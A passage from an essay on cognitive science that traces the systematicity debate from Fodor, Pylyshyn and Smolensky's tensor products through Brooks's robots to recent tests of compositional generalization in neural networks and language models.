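According to Fodor and Pylyshyn, the nodes of a network have no parts, whatever labels a researcher gives them. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, answered that connectionists had already made many attempts to put structured representations into networks. Paul Smolensky's was the most thoroughly worked out. He thought that symbols approximately described something more exact at a lower level, where each familiar concept is a pattern of many small features.

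Smolensky, in *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems*, introduced the *tensor product*, a way of combining patterns so that a network can represent who does what to whom. Let John be the pair of numbers (2, 1) and Mary the pair (1, 3). The two roles are also pairs, (1, 1) for the lover and (1, −1) for the loved. To put John in the role of lover, multiply each of John's numbers by each of the role's numbers, which gives four products. Do the same for Mary as the loved, then add the two results. Four units can hold the sums:

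| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John as lover | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Mary as loved | 1 | −1 | 3 | −3 |
| **John loves Mary** | 3 | 1 | 4 | −2 |
| **Mary loves John** | 3 | −1 | 4 | 2 |

No unit stands for John, and the two thoughts are different patterns over the same units. Adding units 1 and 2, adding units 3 and 4, and halving each sum gives the lover. For the first thought, the result is (2, 1), which is John. For the second, it is (1, 3), which is Mary. Subtracting instead of adding gives the loved. Any network that can combine people with roles in this way can represent both thoughts.

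Fodor (1997), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, argued that this still did not work. He and Brian McLaughlin had earlier objected that when a symbol system has the thought that John loves Mary, the symbol JOHN is physically present and can cause things, but in Smolensky's pattern it is not. The objection seems too strict, because a single layer of connections can do the additions above, so what the network does next can depend on who the lover is even though no unit holds the answer. A better complaint is that Smolensky chose the people, the roles and the multiplication himself, so he showed that a network *can* be systematic but did not explain why people are.

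Smolensky also denied that a concept is represented the same way in every thought. He expected the representation of coffee to differ between coffee in a can and coffee on a tree. Fodor and Pylyshyn replied with an inference: turtles are slower than rabbits, and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, so turtles are slower than Ferraris. If "slower than" meant something a little different each time, nothing would guarantee the conclusion. They were right about the guarantee, but people's reasoning may only need the meanings to be similar enough for it to work most of the time.

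By 1994 several other networks were said to have met the challenge, but according to *On being systematically connectionist* (1994), it was generally unclear whether they had.

### The Churchlands' bet and Brooks's robots

Fodor and Pylyshyn remarked that connectionism had attracted a very mixed group of admirers, including the Dreyfuses, who thought AI had neglected meaning, and the Churchlands, who thought psychologists relied too much on notions such as belief. The Churchlands agreed with Searle that the Chinese room understands nothing, but expected brain-like networks to do better.

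This was a reasonable prediction about capability, and it has proved correct. It is harder to defend as a claim about understanding, because Searle's operator could work through any such network's calculations by hand. If a network also learns to manipulate something like symbols, it is hard to say why symbolic programs were the wrong kind of computation and networks the right kind.

Rodney Brooks of MIT wanted to do without central representations. In *Intelligence without representation*, which he circulated in 1987 and published in 1991, he argued that researchers should build simple creatures that cope with the real world before trying to reproduce human reasoning. His robots had layers of behaviour that ran at the same time. In one called Allen, the lowest layer avoided obstacles, the next made the robot wander, and a third sent it towards distant places. A higher layer could override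 a lower one, but no part of the robot kept a general map or plan.

Another robot, Herbert, collected empty drink cans from offices. One part drove the robot up to a can but sent no message to the arm. The arm started to reach when the wheels stopped turning, and the hand closed when something came between its fingers. Brooks summed up the approach by saying that "the world is its own best model". He insisted that it was not connectionism and did not come from German philosophy, although it has much in common with what Dreyfus took from Heidegger.

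Herbert is a good counterexample to the idea that useful action always needs a central plan. But a robot cannot sense something that is absent or has not happened yet. The philosopher David Kirsh objected in 1991 that much of what people do requires concepts, which Brooks's methods could not easily provide. The history of robot vacuum cleaners supports Kirsh. The first Roomba, which Brooks's company iRobot launched in 2002, did not map the floor. From 2015 the company's better models did, so that they could clean a whole floor without going over the same places at random.

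### Can networks combine what they know?

For thirty years the dispute about systematicity depended mostly on small models and thought experiments. In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested systematicity directly by training networks to turn simple commands, such as "walk twice", into sequences of actions. The networks got over 99 per cent right when the test commands were a random sample of all possible commands. Then Lake and Baroni taught them "jump" only by itself, along with every kind of command for walking, running and looking. Anyone who understood "walk twice" and "jump" would know how to jump twice, but the best network got only about 1 per cent right on commands that combined "jump" with other words.

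In 2020 Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen tested networks on English sentences, and some of their tests were close to the case of John and Mary. For example, a network might be trained on sentences with "hedgehog" only as the subject, then tested on sentences with it as the object. Scores fell from at least 96 per cent on familiar kinds of sentence to between 16 and 35 per cent on new combinations. These results seemed to strongly support Fodor and Pylyshyn's fifth step.

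But researchers later overcame many of these failures. In 2021 Róbert Csordás and colleagues raised the score on Kim and Linzen's test from 35 to 81 per cent, mainly by adjusting details of the network and its training. In 2022 Denny Zhou and colleagues got a language model to solve at least 99 per cent of Lake and Baroni's commands after only 14 worked examples, by having it break each command into simpler ones and write down the results as it went.

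Lake and Baroni returned to the subject in 2023. They trained a network on a long series of small puzzles in which the meanings of the words kept changing, so it had to work out each time how new words combined. They then gave the network and 25 people instructions in an invented language. Both were right about four times in five and made similar mistakes. The network still failed on sentences with more complex structures than those in its training. The result is awkward for both sides, since the people were not perfectly systematic and the network had no built-in symbols.

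In 2025, Florian Redhardt and colleagues reported that ordinary networks learned to combine the parts of a task in new ways just by being made larger and trained on more data, provided that the training examples covered enough of the possible combinations. When a network succeeded, they could recover the separate parts from its hidden units with a linear calculation, much as one can recover John from Smolensky's four numbers.

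Also in 2025, Yukang Yang and colleagues examined the inner workings of language models as they continued patterns of arbitrary items, such as one where the third item repeats the first. Some parts of the network turned each item into a code for its place in the pattern, others continued the pattern in that code, and others looked up the item that belonged there. This comes close to the variable that Pinker and Prince had found lacking in the past-tense model. In *Understanding Large Language Models*, Keller and Eisenmann (2026) call language models purely connectionist, since nothing in the design explicitly encourages symbols, but conclude from such research that symbolic representations have emerged in them anyway.

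In 2025, Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple found that models trained to reason in writing could solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, when it had only a few discs. With more discs they failed completely, even when they were given the method. Critics answered that a solution for ten discs takes 1,023 moves, and that the same models could write a short program that prints them all. The models of late 2026 are much stronger, and have proved new theorems that required combining known ideas in new ways.

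Together, these results count heavily against the claim that a network without built-in symbols cannot be systematic. But they do not show that a network's design guarantees systematicity. The models that can name a celebrity's parent but not the parent's child have the kind of gap that Fodor and Pylyshyn predicted. Networks seem to become systematic through training on enough varied examples. Fodor and Pylyshyn would object that people wrote most of those examples, so the models inherited a systematicity that still needs explaining. That is a good point about human minds, but in making it they would concede that a network can acquire the ability.

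Fodor and Pylyshyn's other option, that a successful network only implements a symbol system, has more support. Yang's experiments are consistent with it, and so are models that reason in writing. They had argued that a network cannot get more memory without changing its connections, whereas a Turing machine only needs more tape. A language model that writes down its intermediate results and reads them back has something like a tape, at least up to the length of text it can handle. Some of its success therefore comes from using written symbols, as people do with pencil and paper.

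The claim that a language model only implements a symbol system is too strong. A programmer can describe exactly what a VAX is doing in terms of its program, without mentioning voltages, but nobody can yet describe a language model this way. Researchers have found symbol-like codes that explain part of what a model does, but it also uses associations and shortcuts that do not fit a tidy program. In 1988 Pinker and Prince suggested that networks might lead to a different account of symbols, rather than replacing them or merely running them. The evidence so far fits that suggestion better than either side of Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma. It is also not enough to support Newell and Simon's necessity claim. To show that a language model is a physical symbol system, their supporters would need a symbolic description that predicts both its mistakes and its correct answers.
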